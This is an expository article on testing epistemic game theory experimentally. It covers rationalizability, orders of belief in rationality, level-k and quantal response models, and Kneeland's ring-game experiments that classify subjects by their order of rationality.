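# Testing the epistemic assumptions of game theory with experimental choices

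## Rationality, belief in rationality, and rationalizable choices

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose outcomes depend on what several people choose. To predict what players will do, a theorist needs some assumption about how they think. Epistemic game theory makes such assumptions explicit by specifying what each player believes about the others' choices and beliefs, and whether she expects them to act rationally. In their handbook survey *Epistemic Game Theory*, Dekel and Siniscalchi (2015) describe the aim as finding out what given assumptions about players' beliefs imply about how they play. The best-known assumption is that every player is rational, believes the others are rational, believes that the others believe this, and so on without end.

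Theorists worked out the main consequences of this assumption in the 1980s. Since about 2015, economists including Terri Kneeland, Larbi Alaoui, Antonio Penta, Amanda Friedenberg and Adam Brandenburger have designed laboratory games in which a player's choice can refute parts of it. Experimenters can't observe players' beliefs, and people can make the same choice for many reasons, so a test has to look for choices that the assumption rules out. Identifying those choices requires some definitions.

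### Games, beliefs and best responses

A game consists of players, a list of actions for each player, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. Payoffs are utilities, numbers whose average each player wants to maximize. In the game below, two players choose at the same time, and both know the payoffs. Player 1 (she) picks the row and Player 2 (he) picks the column. Each cell lists her payoff first.

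| | L | C | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| **T** | 3, 2 | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **B** | 1, 1 | 1, 3 | 5, 0 |

A belief about play is a probability distribution over the other player's actions, and a best response is an action with the highest expected payoff given that belief. If Player 2 thinks Player 1 will pick T with probability *p*, his expected payoff is 1 + *p* from L, 3 − 2*p* from C, and 0 from R. His best response is L when *p* is above two thirds and C when it is below. A player is rational if she chooses a best response to the belief she actually holds, however odd that belief is.

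No such *p* exists for R. Whatever Player 1 does, L gives Player 2 more than R, so L strictly dominates R. An action can also be strictly dominated by a mixture of other actions without being strictly dominated by any one of them. Suppose Player 2 had a fourth action worth 1.4 against either row. Neither L nor C dominates it, because L gives less than 1.4 against B and C gives less than 1.4 against T. But tossing a coin between L and C gives him 1.5 on average against T and 2 against B, so the coin toss strictly dominates the new action. With mixtures included, an action is strictly dominated exactly when it is not a best response to any belief, a result that Dekel and Siniscalchi trace back to 1950. A theorist can therefore find the irrational actions from the payoff table alone.

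Player 1 has beliefs about what Player 2 will play, about what he believes, about what he believes she believes, and so on. This sequence is her hierarchy of beliefs. Each level above the first must cover actions and beliefs jointly, as Dekel and Siniscalchi point out with an example that carries over to this game. Suppose Player 1 gives L and C equal probability, and also gives equal probability to Player 2's being sure of T and his being sure of B. These probabilities don't determine whether she believes he is rational. If she thinks he plays L when he is sure of T and C when he is sure of B, she believes he is rational. If she pairs them the other way round, she is certain that he is irrational.

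Infinite hierarchies are awkward to write down, so theorists use John Harsanyi's type structures. A type structure lists types for each player and gives each type a joint belief about the other player's action and type. Following these beliefs back and forth between the players recovers the whole hierarchy.

### Orders of rationality

From here on, "believes" means "assigns probability 1 to". A player is 1-rational if she is rational, 2-rational if she also believes that the other player is rational, and 3-rational if she also believes that the other player believes that she is rational. In general, an *m*-rational player satisfies the first *m* conditions in this sequence. This numbering follows *Is Bounded Reasoning about Rationality Driven by Limited Ability?* (Friedenberg and Kneeland, 2023). A player who is *m*-rational for every *m* satisfies rationality and common belief of rationality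 (RCBR). RCBR is a stronger assumption than common belief of rationality alone, because it requires that players actually are rational, and beliefs can be false. Dekel and Siniscalchi treat RCBR as a useful benchmark, like perfect competition, rather than as a description of real people.

Applied to the game, the definitions knock out actions one at a time.

R goes first, because no rational Player 2 chooses it.

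For Player 1, B is a good choice if she thinks R is likely enough, since B gives her 5 against R and T gives her 0. But if she is certain that Player 2 is rational, she gives R probability 0. She then prefers T, which gives her 3 against L and 2 against C, while B gives her 1 against either. So no 2-rational Player 1 chooses B. A rational Player 1 who chooses B must give R a probability of at least one sixth if she otherwise expects C, and at least two sevenths if she otherwise expects L. She therefore has more than slight doubt that Player 2 is rational, but a rational Player 1 who chooses T may also have considerable doubt.

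C is eliminated last. A rational Player 2 chooses C only if he believes Player 1 will play B with probability at least one third. If he is 3-rational, he is certain that Player 1 is rational and that she rules out R. He is therefore certain that she will play T, against which L gives him a payoff of 2 and C a payoff of 1.

So R refutes rationality, B refutes 2-rationality and C refutes 3-rationality. B and C each refute the combination of assumptions up to that order, without showing which assumption fails. A Player 2 who picks C may believe that Player 1 is rational but doubts his rationality. He may instead believe that she is irrational and picks B for no reason, but that she believes he is rational. Or he may have chosen without weighing his options. T and L refute none of these assumptions.

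### The characterisation theorem

The deletions in the game followed a general procedure that removes, in each round, every action that is not a best response to any belief about the remaining actions. An action that survives *m* rounds is *m*-rationalizable, and one that survives every round is rationalizable. Since an action is never a best response exactly when it is strictly dominated, this is the same as repeatedly deleting strictly dominated actions. When each player has one action left, as here with T and L, the game is dominance-solvable and the surviving actions are the iteratively undominated (IU) strategies.

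The link to beliefs has two halves:

1. If a player is *m*-rational, her action is *m*-rationalizable.
2. For every *m*-rationalizable action there is a hierarchy of beliefs with which a player is *m*-rational and chooses that action.

RCBR therefore permits exactly the rationalizable actions. Bernheim (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior*, and Pearce (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior and the Problem of Perfection*, independently introduced rationalizability as the answer to what rationality alone implies about play. In Bernheim's account, a player justifies her choice by a conjecture about her opponent's choice, justifies that by a conjecture about his conjecture, and so on, and every choice in the chain must be a best response to some conjecture. Brandenburger and Dekel (1987), in *Rationalizability and Correlated Equilibria*, tied the concept to common knowledge of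 rationality. Tan and Werlang (1988), in *The Bayesian Foundations of Solution Concepts of Games*, showed that rationality plus *l* layers of belief in it leaves the actions that survive *l* + 1 rounds of elimination.

The proof of the first half is by induction on the order of rationality. A rational player chooses a best response to some belief, so her action survives round 1. Suppose *m*-rational players choose actions that survive *m* rounds. An (*m* + 1)-rational player is certain that the others are *m*-rational, and so certain that they will choose such actions. Her own action is a best response to that belief, which is what surviving round *m* + 1 requires. The argument needs belief to mean probability 1, because someone certain of each of two things is certain of both, whereas someone 90% sure of each may be only 80% sure of both.

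The second half of the argument constructs the beliefs. An action that survives *m* + 1 rounds is a best response to some belief about actions that survived *m* rounds. By the previous step, some *m*-rational opponent would choose each of those actions. A player who believes that she faces such opponents, in the proportions her belief requires, and best responds to that belief is (*m* + 1)-rational. For example, C survives two rounds. Player 2 can be certain that Player 1 will pick B because she is certain that he will pick R. C is his best response to B, and B is her best response to R, so he is 2-rational when he picks C. These beliefs do not make him 3-rational, because a Player 1 who is certain of R thinks Player 2 is irrational.

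T and L are consistent with rationality and every order of belief in rationality. Two types are enough to show this. A type of Player 1 plays T and is certain of meeting a type of Player 2 who plays L, and that type of Player 2 is certain of meeting this type of Player 1. Both are rational, each is certain that the other is rational, each is certain that the other is certain of this, and so on.

By the second half of the theorem, every action that survives *m* rounds has an *m*-rational explanation, so no single choice of such an action can count against *m*-rationality. The theorem also does not imply that a player who chooses a surviving action has a high order of rationality. For example, Player 2 will pick L if he is certain of T for any reason, including a hunch that Player 1 always picks the top row.

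With three or more players, the rationalizable actions can depend on whether a player may believe that the others' choices are correlated. Bernheim and Pearce required each player to treat the others' choices as independent, and Brandenburger and Dekel showed what changes without that restriction. In their example, Player 3 can bet that Player 1 will go up, bet that she will go down, or take a third action. A correct bet has a payoff of 1. The third action has a payoff of 0.7 if Players 1 and 2 match, up with left or down with right. If Player 3 is certain that they will match and thinks the two ways of matching are equally likely, the third action has an expected payoff of 0.7 and either bet only 0.5. If she treats their choices as independent, a match is never more likely than Player 1's more likely action, so betting on that action always has a higher expected payoff. Repeated deletion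 of strictly dominated actions corresponds to the version that allows correlated beliefs. The two versions coincide when there are only two players or when each player's payoff depends on only one other player.

### Why rationalizable play need not be equilibrium play

Most applied game theory uses Nash equilibrium, a combination of actions in which each player's action is a best response to what the others actually do. In the game above, the only equilibrium is T with L, the same answer as RCBR. The two agree there because the game is dominance-solvable, but RCBR does not guarantee equilibrium in general. Pacuit and Roy, in *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory*, use a game in which Ann chooses top or bottom, Bob chooses left or right, and both get 1 if they match (top with left, bottom with right) and 0 otherwise. Each action is a best response to one of the opponent's actions, so none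 is deleted. Ann may play top because she is certain Bob will play left, while Bob plays right because he is certain Ann will play bottom. Both satisfy RCBR, but they get 0 and are not in equilibrium because their beliefs about each other's actions are wrong.

Bernheim gave a more striking example, a game in which each player uses his second action in the only equilibrium, but the first and third actions are also rationalizable. Player A would use his first action if he expected B's third. B would use his third if he expected A's third, A would use his third if he expected B's first, and B would use his first if he expected A's first, which returns the chain to its start. If both players kept to these actions and guessed equally well, each would average 3.5, against 3 in the equilibrium. Bernheim concluded that whether people expect an equilibrium is a question of psychology. He used Thomas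 Schelling's example of two people who must meet in New York without having arranged where. Two natives go to Grand Central Station and two tourists go to the Empire State Building, but a native and a tourist who know each other's habits have no obvious place to meet.

*Epistemic conditions for Nash equilibrium* (Aumann and Brandenburger, 1995) shows that two players' beliefs about each other's play form an equilibrium if each knows the payoffs, knows that the other is rational, and knows the other's belief. If I know your belief and know that you are rational, I expect you to choose only best responses to that belief. You reason likewise about me, so our beliefs form an equilibrium, possibly one that spreads probability over several actions. With three or more players, their beliefs must also derive from a common prior, a single probability distribution they all start from, and their beliefs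 about play must be common knowledge. Knowing another person's belief is a strong assumption in a laboratory where strangers play a game once. Dekel and Siniscalchi think that strategic reasoning alone cannot produce equilibrium, and that learning from experience may justify it better.

Many belief restrictions lie between RCBR and equilibrium. They limit what players may believe beyond what reasoning about rationality requires. If custom makes Ann and Bob certain of top and left, and this is common belief, then RCBR together with the custom predicts top and left, even though the payoff table has not changed. Robert Aumann and Jacques Dreze, whom Pacuit and Roy quote, made the point with a three-party parliament. The possible winning coalitions are the same whether each party holds a third of the seats or they hold 49, 39 and 12 percent, but the parties' expectations of one another are quite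 different.

### Level-k and cognitive hierarchy models

Bernheim already doubted that people check their conjectures through more than a few layers. Experimenters most often describe such short chains of reasoning with models that restrict beliefs by fixing where the chain starts. In a level-k model, level 0 follows a simple rule, such as choosing at random, and each level *k* best-responds to level *k* − 1. The standard example is the guessing game in Nagel (1995), *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, where 15 to 18 people each chose a number from 0 to 100 and the one closest to a fixed fraction of the mean won a prize. If level 0 averages 50 and the fraction is two thirds, a level-1 player chooses about 33 and a level-2 player about 22, while in the only equilibrium everyone chooses 0. In the first round, with fractions of one half and two thirds, nobody chose 0, almost half the choices were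 near level 1 or level 2, and at most a tenth were at level 3 or beyond. In the cognitive hierarchy model of Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, a player who thinks *k* steps instead best-responds to a mixture of everyone who thinks fewer steps, in their true proportions, and ignores the possibility that others think at least as many steps. The number of steps follows a Poisson distribution, whose only parameter is the average, and an average of about 1.5 fits many games.

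The difference matters in the T/B game. Suppose level 0 chooses at random. Level 1 then picks B as Player 1 and C as Player 2. A level-2 Player 2 expects B and also picks C, while a level-3 Player 2 expects T and picks L. In the cognitive hierarchy model with an average of 1.5 steps, a Player 2 who thinks at least one step never picks L. He always takes into account the random and one-step players, who together make B more than 40% likely, and C is his best response whenever B is more than a third likely.

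Nagel's game is poorly suited to refuting rationality itself. When the fraction is two thirds, numbers above 67 are only weakly dominated, meaning that another choice is never worse and sometimes better. These numbers, which look like mistakes, made up 10 percent of first-round choices in those sessions. But a player who chose 90 may be rational by the definition used here, because 90 is a best response to the strange belief that all 14 other players will say 100. Two thirds of the mean would then be about 66, and 90 would win the whole prize as the nearest number. To refute rationality with a single choice, an experimenter needs an action like R, which is not a best response to any belief.

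## What a choice reveals when the belief behind it is unseen

An experimenter who runs the T/B game sees a row and a column and must infer the players' beliefs from them. Economists call this problem identification, which means determining what the data and the stated assumptions imply about an unobserved quantity. The theorem on surviving actions makes the inference easy in one direction. If a rational Player 1 chooses B, she is not 2-rational, whatever else she believes.

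T is much less informative. Suppose Player 1 gives R probability *r* and otherwise expects L. T then has an expected payoff of 3(1 − *r*) and B has (1 − *r*) + 5*r* = 1 + 4*r*, so T is optimal as long as *r* is at most 2/7. A Player 1 who sees a 25 percent chance that Player 2 will pick R, which pays him nothing whatever she does, therefore picks T just as a 2-rational player does. A Player 1 who tosses a coin also picks T half the time, without having any view of Player 2.

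Changing the payoffs can shrink this blind spot but not remove it. If B's payoff against R were *X* instead of 5, the rounds of deletion would be the same and the limit would be 2/(*X* + 2), which is 1/11 when *X* is 20 and 2 percent when *X* is 98. Since belief means probability 1, no finite payoff can distinguish a player who believes that the other is rational from a player with a small enough doubt.

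### Upper bounds and exact figures

A player's rationality bound is the highest *m* for which she is *m*-rational. If her choice survives two rounds of deletion but not the third, she is not 3-rational, so her bound is at most 2. It may well be lower, since a player with a bound of 1 could make the same choice if she happened to hold a belief that made it optimal. Choices therefore give an upper bound on the order of rationality.

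Friedenberg and Kneeland assign each subject the highest rationality bound that her choices allow. In one example, Player 1 has a dominant action, but Player 2 suspects that she might instead choose any action that could pay her 6, her lucky number. If he gives this a probability of 5 percent, his best response is still his IU strategy, so they would record a bound of 2, although by definition his bound is only 1. The payoffs make him switch to another action at 10 percent, so at 20 percent his choice would reveal his doubt.

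Their main experiment uses ring games. Player 1 has a dominant action, and the payoffs of Players 2, 3 and 4 each depend on the action of the player numbered just before them. Player 1's payoff depends on Player 4's action. Every subject plays all four roles. This matters because a subject might pick the IU strategy as Player 4, which takes four orders of rationality to reach by reasoning, but fail to pick it as Player 2, which takes two. Friedenberg and Kneeland assign her a bound of 1, although her choice as Player 4 would suggest a bound of 4 if viewed alone.

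The number assigned to a subject is an upper bound on her order of rationality, except at the top of the scale. A subject who passes in all four roles may be 4-rational or 40-rational, but Friedenberg and Kneeland assign her 4. *Higher Orders of Rationality and the Structure of Games* (Cerigioni, Germano and colleagues, 2021) gives a subject who passes everything a bound of infinity, since none of her choices rule it out.

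To get an exact count of 2-rational people, the experimenter has to assume something about how people with lower orders of rationality choose. Suppose 100 people play as Player 1 and 75 choose T. On these data alone, at most 75 people are 2-rational, and possibly none, because all 75 might expect L but see a 20 percent chance of R. If everyone who is not 2-rational tosses a coin, the 25 choices of B must come from about 50 coin-tossers, leaving about 50 people who are 2-rational. If everyone who is not 2-rational picks B instead, 75 people are 2-rational.

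*Identifying Higher-Order Rationality* (Kneeland, 2015) used an exclusion restriction to obtain exact figures for individuals. This restriction assumes that a player who reasons only *m* steps does not respond to payoff changes more than *m* steps away. Friedenberg and Kneeland did not need this assumption because their question required only the maximum. They also did not ask subjects for their beliefs, because asking what others think that others think may prompt reasoning that the subject would not otherwise have done.

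### How much a test can exclude

A subject can pass a test by luck, and the chance of that depends on how many patterns of choice would pass. If each subject plays the T/B game in both roles, there are six possible patterns (two rows times three columns). Four avoid R and so are consistent with rationality. Two, T with L and T with C, are consistent with 2-rationality, and only T with L is consistent with anything higher. Friedenberg and Kneeland's subjects made eight choices, one in each role of two ring games, with four actions available each time. For each role, a subject choosing at random has one chance in sixteen of picking the right action in both games.

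| Order of rationality | Share of patterns that pass, T/B game in both roles | Share that pass, Friedenberg and Kneeland's eight choices |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 in 6 | 1 in 16 |
| 2 | 2 in 6 | 1 in 256 |
| 3 | 1 in 6 | 1 in 4,096 |
| 4 | 1 in 6 | 1 in 65,536 |

If all 295 subjects had clicked at random, about 277 would have chosen a dominated action at least once, but only 27 did. Forty-four subjects passed in all four roles, whereas random clicking would produce one such subject in roughly 220 experiments of that size.

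The idea of measuring a theory by the fraction of possible data sets it can exactly explain goes back to Reinhard Selten, who proposed it in 1991, as Fudenberg, Gao and Liang (2020) recount in *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* The smaller the fraction, the stronger the evidence for the theory when it fits the data. This is one reason Cerigioni and colleagues want each step of a test to leave a single surviving action. In the two-thirds version of Nagel's guessing game, they count a choice of 17 as consistent with order 4. But roughly a fifth of the available numbers would get that classification or a higher one, and the subject may have picked 17 for a reason unrelated to the game, such as her birthday.

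Repeating the identical game would guard mainly against random choice. A Player 1 who always takes the top row passes the test every time until someone swaps the rows. One who always believes R has a 20 percent chance passes even with the rows swapped, and she fails only if the payoffs change, for example if *X* is raised. So it helps to give each subject several games that differ in ways that help distinguish the rival explanations.

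### The assumptions that come along

When Player 1 picks B, the experimenter has evidence against the combined assumption that she is 2-rational, that her utility equals the money in the table, that she read the table correctly, and that she clicked where she meant to. When a subject plays several games, the experimenter also has to assume that her beliefs did not change between them. Any of these assumptions could be the false one.

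**Money and utility.** Risk attitudes don't affect the deletions in the T/B game. Each one compares amounts of money cell by cell, so anybody who prefers more money to less will agree with it. The limits on doubt do depend on risk attitudes. If Player 1's utility is the square root of the money, 2/7 falls to about a quarter. Deletions that rely on a mixture depend on them too. A coin toss between L and C ruled out Player 2's fourth action, a sure 1.4. But if he needs 1.4 for a bus ticket and has no use for more, the sure 1.4 is his best choice whenever he is unsure of the row. Friedenberg and Kneeland's ring games avoid this problem. Player 1's dominant action pays more than each alternative in every column, and a 2-rational Player 2 is certain that Player 1 will choose it, so he is only comparing four sure amounts.

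Concern for other people is a more serious problem, because it can invalidate even the simplest deletion. Suppose Player 2 cares about the sum of the two payoffs and expects B. R then gives a total of 5, against 4 from C and 2 from L, so R is his best response. A ring game limits such motives, since each choice affects the earnings of only one other participant. Friedenberg and Kneeland also matched their subjects anonymously and at random. Other experimenters have gone further by having subjects play against computers, or against the recorded choices of people whose earnings can no longer change.

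Outside the laboratory, economists usually can't observe players' payoffs. The revealed-preference approach, which *The Empirical Implications of Rank in Bimatrix Games* (2013) defends as unavoidable for a science of behaviour, therefore tests a theory by checking whether it would predict what people did under any payoffs. For RCBR in a single game, such payoffs always exist. In the T/B situation, suppose Player 1 prefers T against L and B against R, while Player 2 gets 2 for answering T with L or B with R, 0 for answering T with R or B with L, and always 1.5 for C. Each of the five actions is then a best response to some belief about the other player's choice, so all five survive every round of deletion, and no observed choice in this game can refute RCBR.

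When payoffs are unobserved, a test has to rely on some link between observations. *On the Existence of Low-Rank Explanations for Mixed Strategy Behavior* (2013) looks for one pair of payoff tables that would make every observation in a data set a strict Nash equilibrium, meaning that each player would lose by deviating. A linear program, a type of optimization problem that computers solve quickly, finds such tables or establishes that there are none. The equilibria have to be strict because a table with the same payoff in every cell would otherwise explain any data. *Discerning Solution Concepts* (Kashaev and Salcedo, 2019) gives conditions under which data on choices and observable circumstances are enough to distinguish rationalizable play from Nash equilibrium, collusion and maxmin play, in which each player chooses the strategy with the best worst case. Experimenters avoid the problem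 of unobserved payoffs by announcing them, but they then have to make an assumption about how subjects value money.

Someone who picks B after misreading the table looks the same as someone who picks B because they doubt Player 2 is rational. Friedenberg and Kneeland paid £3 to subjects who answered every quiz question correctly on the first attempt, and 89 percent did. Subjects who still hadn't answered everything correctly after three attempts went to a low-stakes game against a computer. Everyone had to spend at least 90 seconds on each game and could reopen the instructions at any time. The supplement to Kneeland's 2015 paper includes her instructions, her quiz and every subject's actions, so readers can redo the classification. A quiz can't show whether subjects think the others understood the game. But a Player 1 who picks B because she suspects Player 2 misread the table does doubt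 that he is rational, so she is classified correctly.

**Stable beliefs.** The upper bound takes the worst result across roles. A subject who is 3-rational in one game and only 1-rational in the next can end up with a bound of 1, which describes neither her best nor her typical reasoning. Cerigioni and colleagues identify this as a problem with using a series of different dominance-solvable games, because changing the game may change a subject's beliefs. Withholding feedback helps, because a subject who never learns what the others chose can't revise her beliefs in response. Friedenberg and Kneeland gave no feedback and put the games in random order so that practice would not always favour the same role. They also let subjects revise their choices at the end.

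People make mistakes, and the deletion argument doesn't account for them. Fudenberg and colleagues assembled data on first-time play in 466 games with three actions per player. The median strictly dominated action got 3 percent of the choices, but one got 35 percent. Cerigioni and colleagues report that up to 77 percent of subjects changed an action at least once when Lim and Xiong had them play Kneeland's ring games several times.

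Testing subjects on eight choices makes it almost impossible to pass by luck, but it also makes accidental failures fairly common. The 27 subjects in Friedenberg and Kneeland's experiment who chose a dominated action did so in a role where they made only two choices. If all of these were slips, the rate was a little under 5 percent per choice. At that rate, about a third of perfect reasoners would slip at least once in eight choices and either miss the top classification or not be classified at all. A slip can also push the measured bound below the true one.

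Friedenberg and Kneeland tested whether slips could explain all the failures. They ran two versions of their ring games that differ only in how Player 1's payoff rows are arranged. The rearrangement doesn't change her dominant action, the other players' payoffs or anyone's IU strategy. If subjects departed from the IU strategy only by misclicking, or by making bigger mistakes when these reduced their payoffs less, the two versions should produce the same distribution of choices. The choices differed too much to have come from a single distribution. So some of the departures came from subjects responding to Player 1's payoffs, including the payoffs of actions that a rational Player 1 never takes.

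### A model that fits any data

A theory that allows too much error can end up excluding nothing. The best-known example is quantal response equilibrium, which Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced in 1995. Each player correctly anticipates how often the others choose each action, and so knows the average payoff of each of her own actions. But a random error, zero on average, distorts her view of each payoff, and she picks the action that looks best. The model fitted many experiments in which Nash equilibrium failed, well enough that Camerer, Ho and Chong proposed it as the new benchmark.

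Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, proved that in any single game with finitely many players and actions, quantal response equilibrium can match any pattern of behaviour in which every action occurs at least sometimes. The T/B game illustrates their construction. Suppose that 60 percent of Player 2s choose L, 30 percent C and 10 percent R, and that 80 percent of Player 1s choose B. Against these Player 2s, T is worth 2.4 on average and B only 1.4, so most Player 1s choose the worse action. Some Player 2s also choose badly, since R is never worth choosing. Now suppose Player 1 sees the value of T without error, but her error on B is +1.5 with probability 0.8 and −6 with probability 0.2, which averages zero. With probability 0.8, B looks worth 2.9 to her, which is more than T, so she picks B exactly 80 percent of the time.

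Against these rows, L is worth 1.2 to Player 2, C is worth 2.6 and R is worth 0. He sees the value of C without error. He overestimates R by 10 one time in ten and underestimates it by 10/9 otherwise. He overestimates L by 2 two times in three and underestimates it by 4 otherwise. R therefore looks best 10 percent of the time. In the remaining 90 percent, L looks best two times in three and C one time in three, so he chooses L 60 percent of the time and C 30 percent. This fits the data perfectly, but suitably chosen errors would fit any other percentages just as well.

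The errors here are independent across actions, but their distributions differ. Haile and colleagues show that the result also holds when every action has the same error distribution and the errors can be correlated. Most applications assume both independence and identical distributions, usually in the logit form, where one number sets the size of the errors. An action with a higher average payoff must then be chosen more often, so choosing B 80 percent of the time would refute the model. The assumptions about errors rule out that pattern of choices, and few people would defend them for their own sake.

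Their remedy is to compare games. If the distribution of errors stays the same when the payoffs change, then raising the average payoff of one action while leaving the others alone cannot make people choose it less often. Many papers that fitted the logit version to several treatments dropped this restriction by estimating a separate error size for each treatment. In *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium* (2005), Goeree, Holt and Palfrey accepted that no data can reject the model without restrictions on errors, and proposed placing those restrictions directly on how choice frequencies respond to payoffs. *Testing the Quantal Response Hypothesis* (2019) tested the model on a series of matching pennies games, in which one player wants the two choices to match and the other wants them to differ, without assuming a particular form for the errors. The pooled data rejected the model, but the test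 could not reject it for over half of the individual subjects.

Selten's fraction doesn't help with models like these, because a model with errors rarely explains a data set exactly but can come close to a great many. Fudenberg and colleagues used a simulation instead. They generated random hypothetical data, requiring only that no strictly dominated action get more than a third of the choices and no dominant one less than a third, and measured how closely each model could fit the data. Their restrictiveness scale runs from 0, for a model that fits every such data set, to 1, for a model that never improves on predicting that all actions are chosen equally often. They then measured how much of the possible improvement over that equal-frequency prediction each model achieved on real choices.

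The cognitive hierarchy model scored 0.92 for restrictiveness on the 466 games and captured 44 percent of the possible improvement. A three-parameter version of cumulative prospect theory, the leading psychological model of choice between gambles, captured 95 percent in its own domain but had a restrictiveness of only 0.29, so a good part of its success came from flexibility. The number of parameters is a poor guide to a model's restrictiveness. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) cites scores from 0.28 to 0.92 for models of choice under risk, with wide differences between models that have the same number of parameters.

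The best-performing model on the games, which Fudenberg and colleagues call logit level-1, was simpler than the cognitive hierarchy model. It assumes that everyone expects the opponent to choose at random and responds to that with some error. It captured 73 percent of the possible improvement and was slightly more restrictive than the hierarchy model, at 0.93. Combining the hierarchy with logit errors added almost nothing to the fit and lowered the restrictiveness to 0.82. The researchers took these results as a sign that much first-time play is not very strategic. The results also mean that a model in which nobody holds any belief about anyone's rationality predicts a large part of such play, so a test of those beliefs needs games in which that model and RCBR lead to different choices.

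## Ring games: measuring how many steps a player reasons about rationality

In Kneeland's ring games, a subject who expects the others to choose at random chooses differently from one who satisfies RCBR. Every subject played two rings that are identical except for one player's payoffs. Under the exclusion restriction, a subject's reaction to that change identifies her exact order of rationality.

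### One ring, two games

Four players choose a, b or c at the same time. As in the later ring games described above, Player 1 has a dominant action and each player's payoff depends on their own choice and the preceding player's, with Player 4 preceding Player 1. The table below shows an example. The payoffs for Player 2, and for Player 1 in Game 1, come from *Identifying high-order rationality*, a post about the study on a University of British Columbia blog. The other payoffs are illustrative and give the same solution as Kneeland's experiment. Each cell lists the action's payoffs when the preceding player chooses a, b and c, in that order.

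| Action | Player 1, Game 1 | Player 1, Game 2 | Player 2 | Player 3 | Player 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | 12, 16, 14 | 8, 12, 10 | 20, 14, 8 | 14, 18, 4 | 8, 20, 12 |
| **b** | 8, 12, 10 | 6, 10, 8 | 16, 2, 18 | 20, 8, 14 | 0, 8, 16 |
| **c** | 6, 10, 8 | 12, 16, 14 | 0, 16, 16 | 0, 16, 18 | 18, 12, 6 |

The games differ only in Player 1's payoffs. Her dominant action is a in Game 1 and c in Game 2. The other three players have no dominated actions, because each of their actions is the best response to one of the preceding player's actions.

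In Game 1, a Player 2 who is certain that Player 1 is rational expects a and answers with a, which pays him 20. A Player 3 who is certain that Player 2 reasons this way answers with b, and a Player 4 who is certain that Player 3 reasons this way answers with a. In Game 2, the same reasoning starts from c and leads to b for Player 2, a for Player 3 and c for Player 4. Every player's IU strategy therefore differs between the two games, so nobody can play it in both by choosing the same row. Player k again needs k orders of rationality to reach the IU strategy by reasoning.

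### From an upper bound to an exact order

A subject who plays the IU strategies as Players 1 and 2 in both games but not as Player 3 has an order of at most 2. To conclude that her order is exactly 2, the experimenter has to rule out that she chose correctly as Player 2 for some reason other than believing that Player 1 is rational.

The exclusion restriction rules this out. The payoff tables are numbered from the choosing player's point of view. Her own table is first, the table of the player whose action affects her is second, and so on around the ring. As Jin (2016) restates the assumption in *Essays on Behavioral and Experimental Game Theory*, a player whose order is exactly *m* (*m* ≥ 1) chooses the same action in any two games whose first *m* tables are identical.

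Only Player 1's table changes between the two games. It is the second table for a subject playing as Player 2, the third for Player 3 and the fourth for Player 4. A subject of order 1 considers only the first table, her own, so she must repeat her action as Player 2, 3 or 4. For a subject of order 2, 2-rationality requires the IU strategies as Players 1 and 2, and the restriction requires her to repeat her action as Players 3 and 4. The same argument gives the other rows below, where "a, c" means a in Game 1 and c in Game 2.

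| Exact order | As Player 1 | As Player 2 | As Player 3 | As Player 4 | Patterns that fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a, c | same action twice | same action twice | same action twice | 27 |
| 2 | a, c | a, b | same action twice | same action twice | 9 |
| 3 | a, c | a, b | b, a | same action twice | 3 |
| 4 or more | a, c | a, b | b, a | a, c | 1 |

No pattern fits two rows. With the restriction, switching from a to b as Player 2 is evidence that a subject is at least 2-rational.

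A subject of order 0 need not be rational. In Kneeland's model, such a player doesn't respond even to changes in her own payoffs, so she would choose the same action in all four positions. In practice, order 0 was the category for subjects whose choices fitted none of the four rows.

Level-k studies identify exact levels by making a stronger assumption, a fixed rule for how level-0 players choose. In this ring, a level-1 player who expects random choices picks the row with the highest total payoff, which is *a* as Player 2, *b* as Player 3 and *a* as Player 4. These are the IU strategies of Game 1, so she would look 4-rational from Game 1 alone. Only her choices in Game 2 show that she isn't, because she makes the same three choices there and none of them is the IU strategy.

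The exclusion restriction can hold even if level 0 does not choose at random. A subject who expects everyone to choose c, for whatever reason, will play b as Player 2, c as Player 3 and b as Player 4 in both games, so she fits order 1 as well as someone who expects random choices. Jin shows that the restriction requires players to believe that the irrational player at the end of their chain of reasoning does not react to changes in his own payoffs. Choosing at random and always taking the top row both satisfy this, but a habit that depends on the payoffs violates it, even if it leads to bad choices.

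### The subjects and their orders

Kneeland's 116 subjects each made eight choices, one in every position of both games. They were matched with new, anonymous partners each time, had to spend at least 90 seconds on each game, and saw no results until the end, when one randomly chosen game determined their pay. Eighty subjects always saw the four payoff tables in the same order. The other 36 saw them in random order, so the layout could not lead them along the chain. Ten of these 36 reached order 4, compared with 16 of the 80, and Jin reports that the two distributions do not differ statistically.

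Kneeland assigned each subject the order of rationality whose predicted pattern matched the subject's eight choices, allowing one mismatch. If two orders fitted equally well, she assigned the lower one. If even the closest pattern was off by two or more choices, she assigned order 0. Of the 116 subjects, 79 matched a pattern exactly and 30 matched with one error. Of the 6,561 possible combinations of choices, 40 match a pattern exactly, so a subject choosing at random would have about a 1 in 160 chance of an exact match, and about a 6 percent chance of a match with at most one error.

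The Kneeland abstract reports cumulative shares. The shares at each exact order follow from her subject-by-subject data.

| Order | Subjects | Share at exactly this order | Share at this order or higher, as published |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 6% | |
| 1 | 27 | 23% | 93% |
| 2 | 31 | 27% | 71% |
| 3 | 25 | 22% | 44% |
| 4 or more | 26 | 22% | 22% |

Of the 116 subjects, 109 (94 percent) were at order 1 or higher. Six of the seven at order 0 chose a dominated action as Player 1, which a rational player would not do. The seventh chose the dominant action both times, and each of her other choices is a best response to some belief, so she may well be rational. She is at order 0 because those other choices didn't fit a pattern. Subjects who failed the five-question quiz on the instructions tended to be at lower orders. Five of the seven at order 0 failed it, compared with two of the 26 at order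 4, so some subjects may be at the lowest orders because they had trouble reading the tables.

The rule for ties affects the results more than one might expect when only one error is allowed. Sixteen subjects fitted two orders equally well. Nine of them made every choice an order-4 player would make except for one as Player 3, but were classified as order 2 because their choices were also one error away from the order-2 pattern. If all 16 had received the higher order instead, 31 percent of subjects would be at order 4 and 54 percent at order 3 or above.

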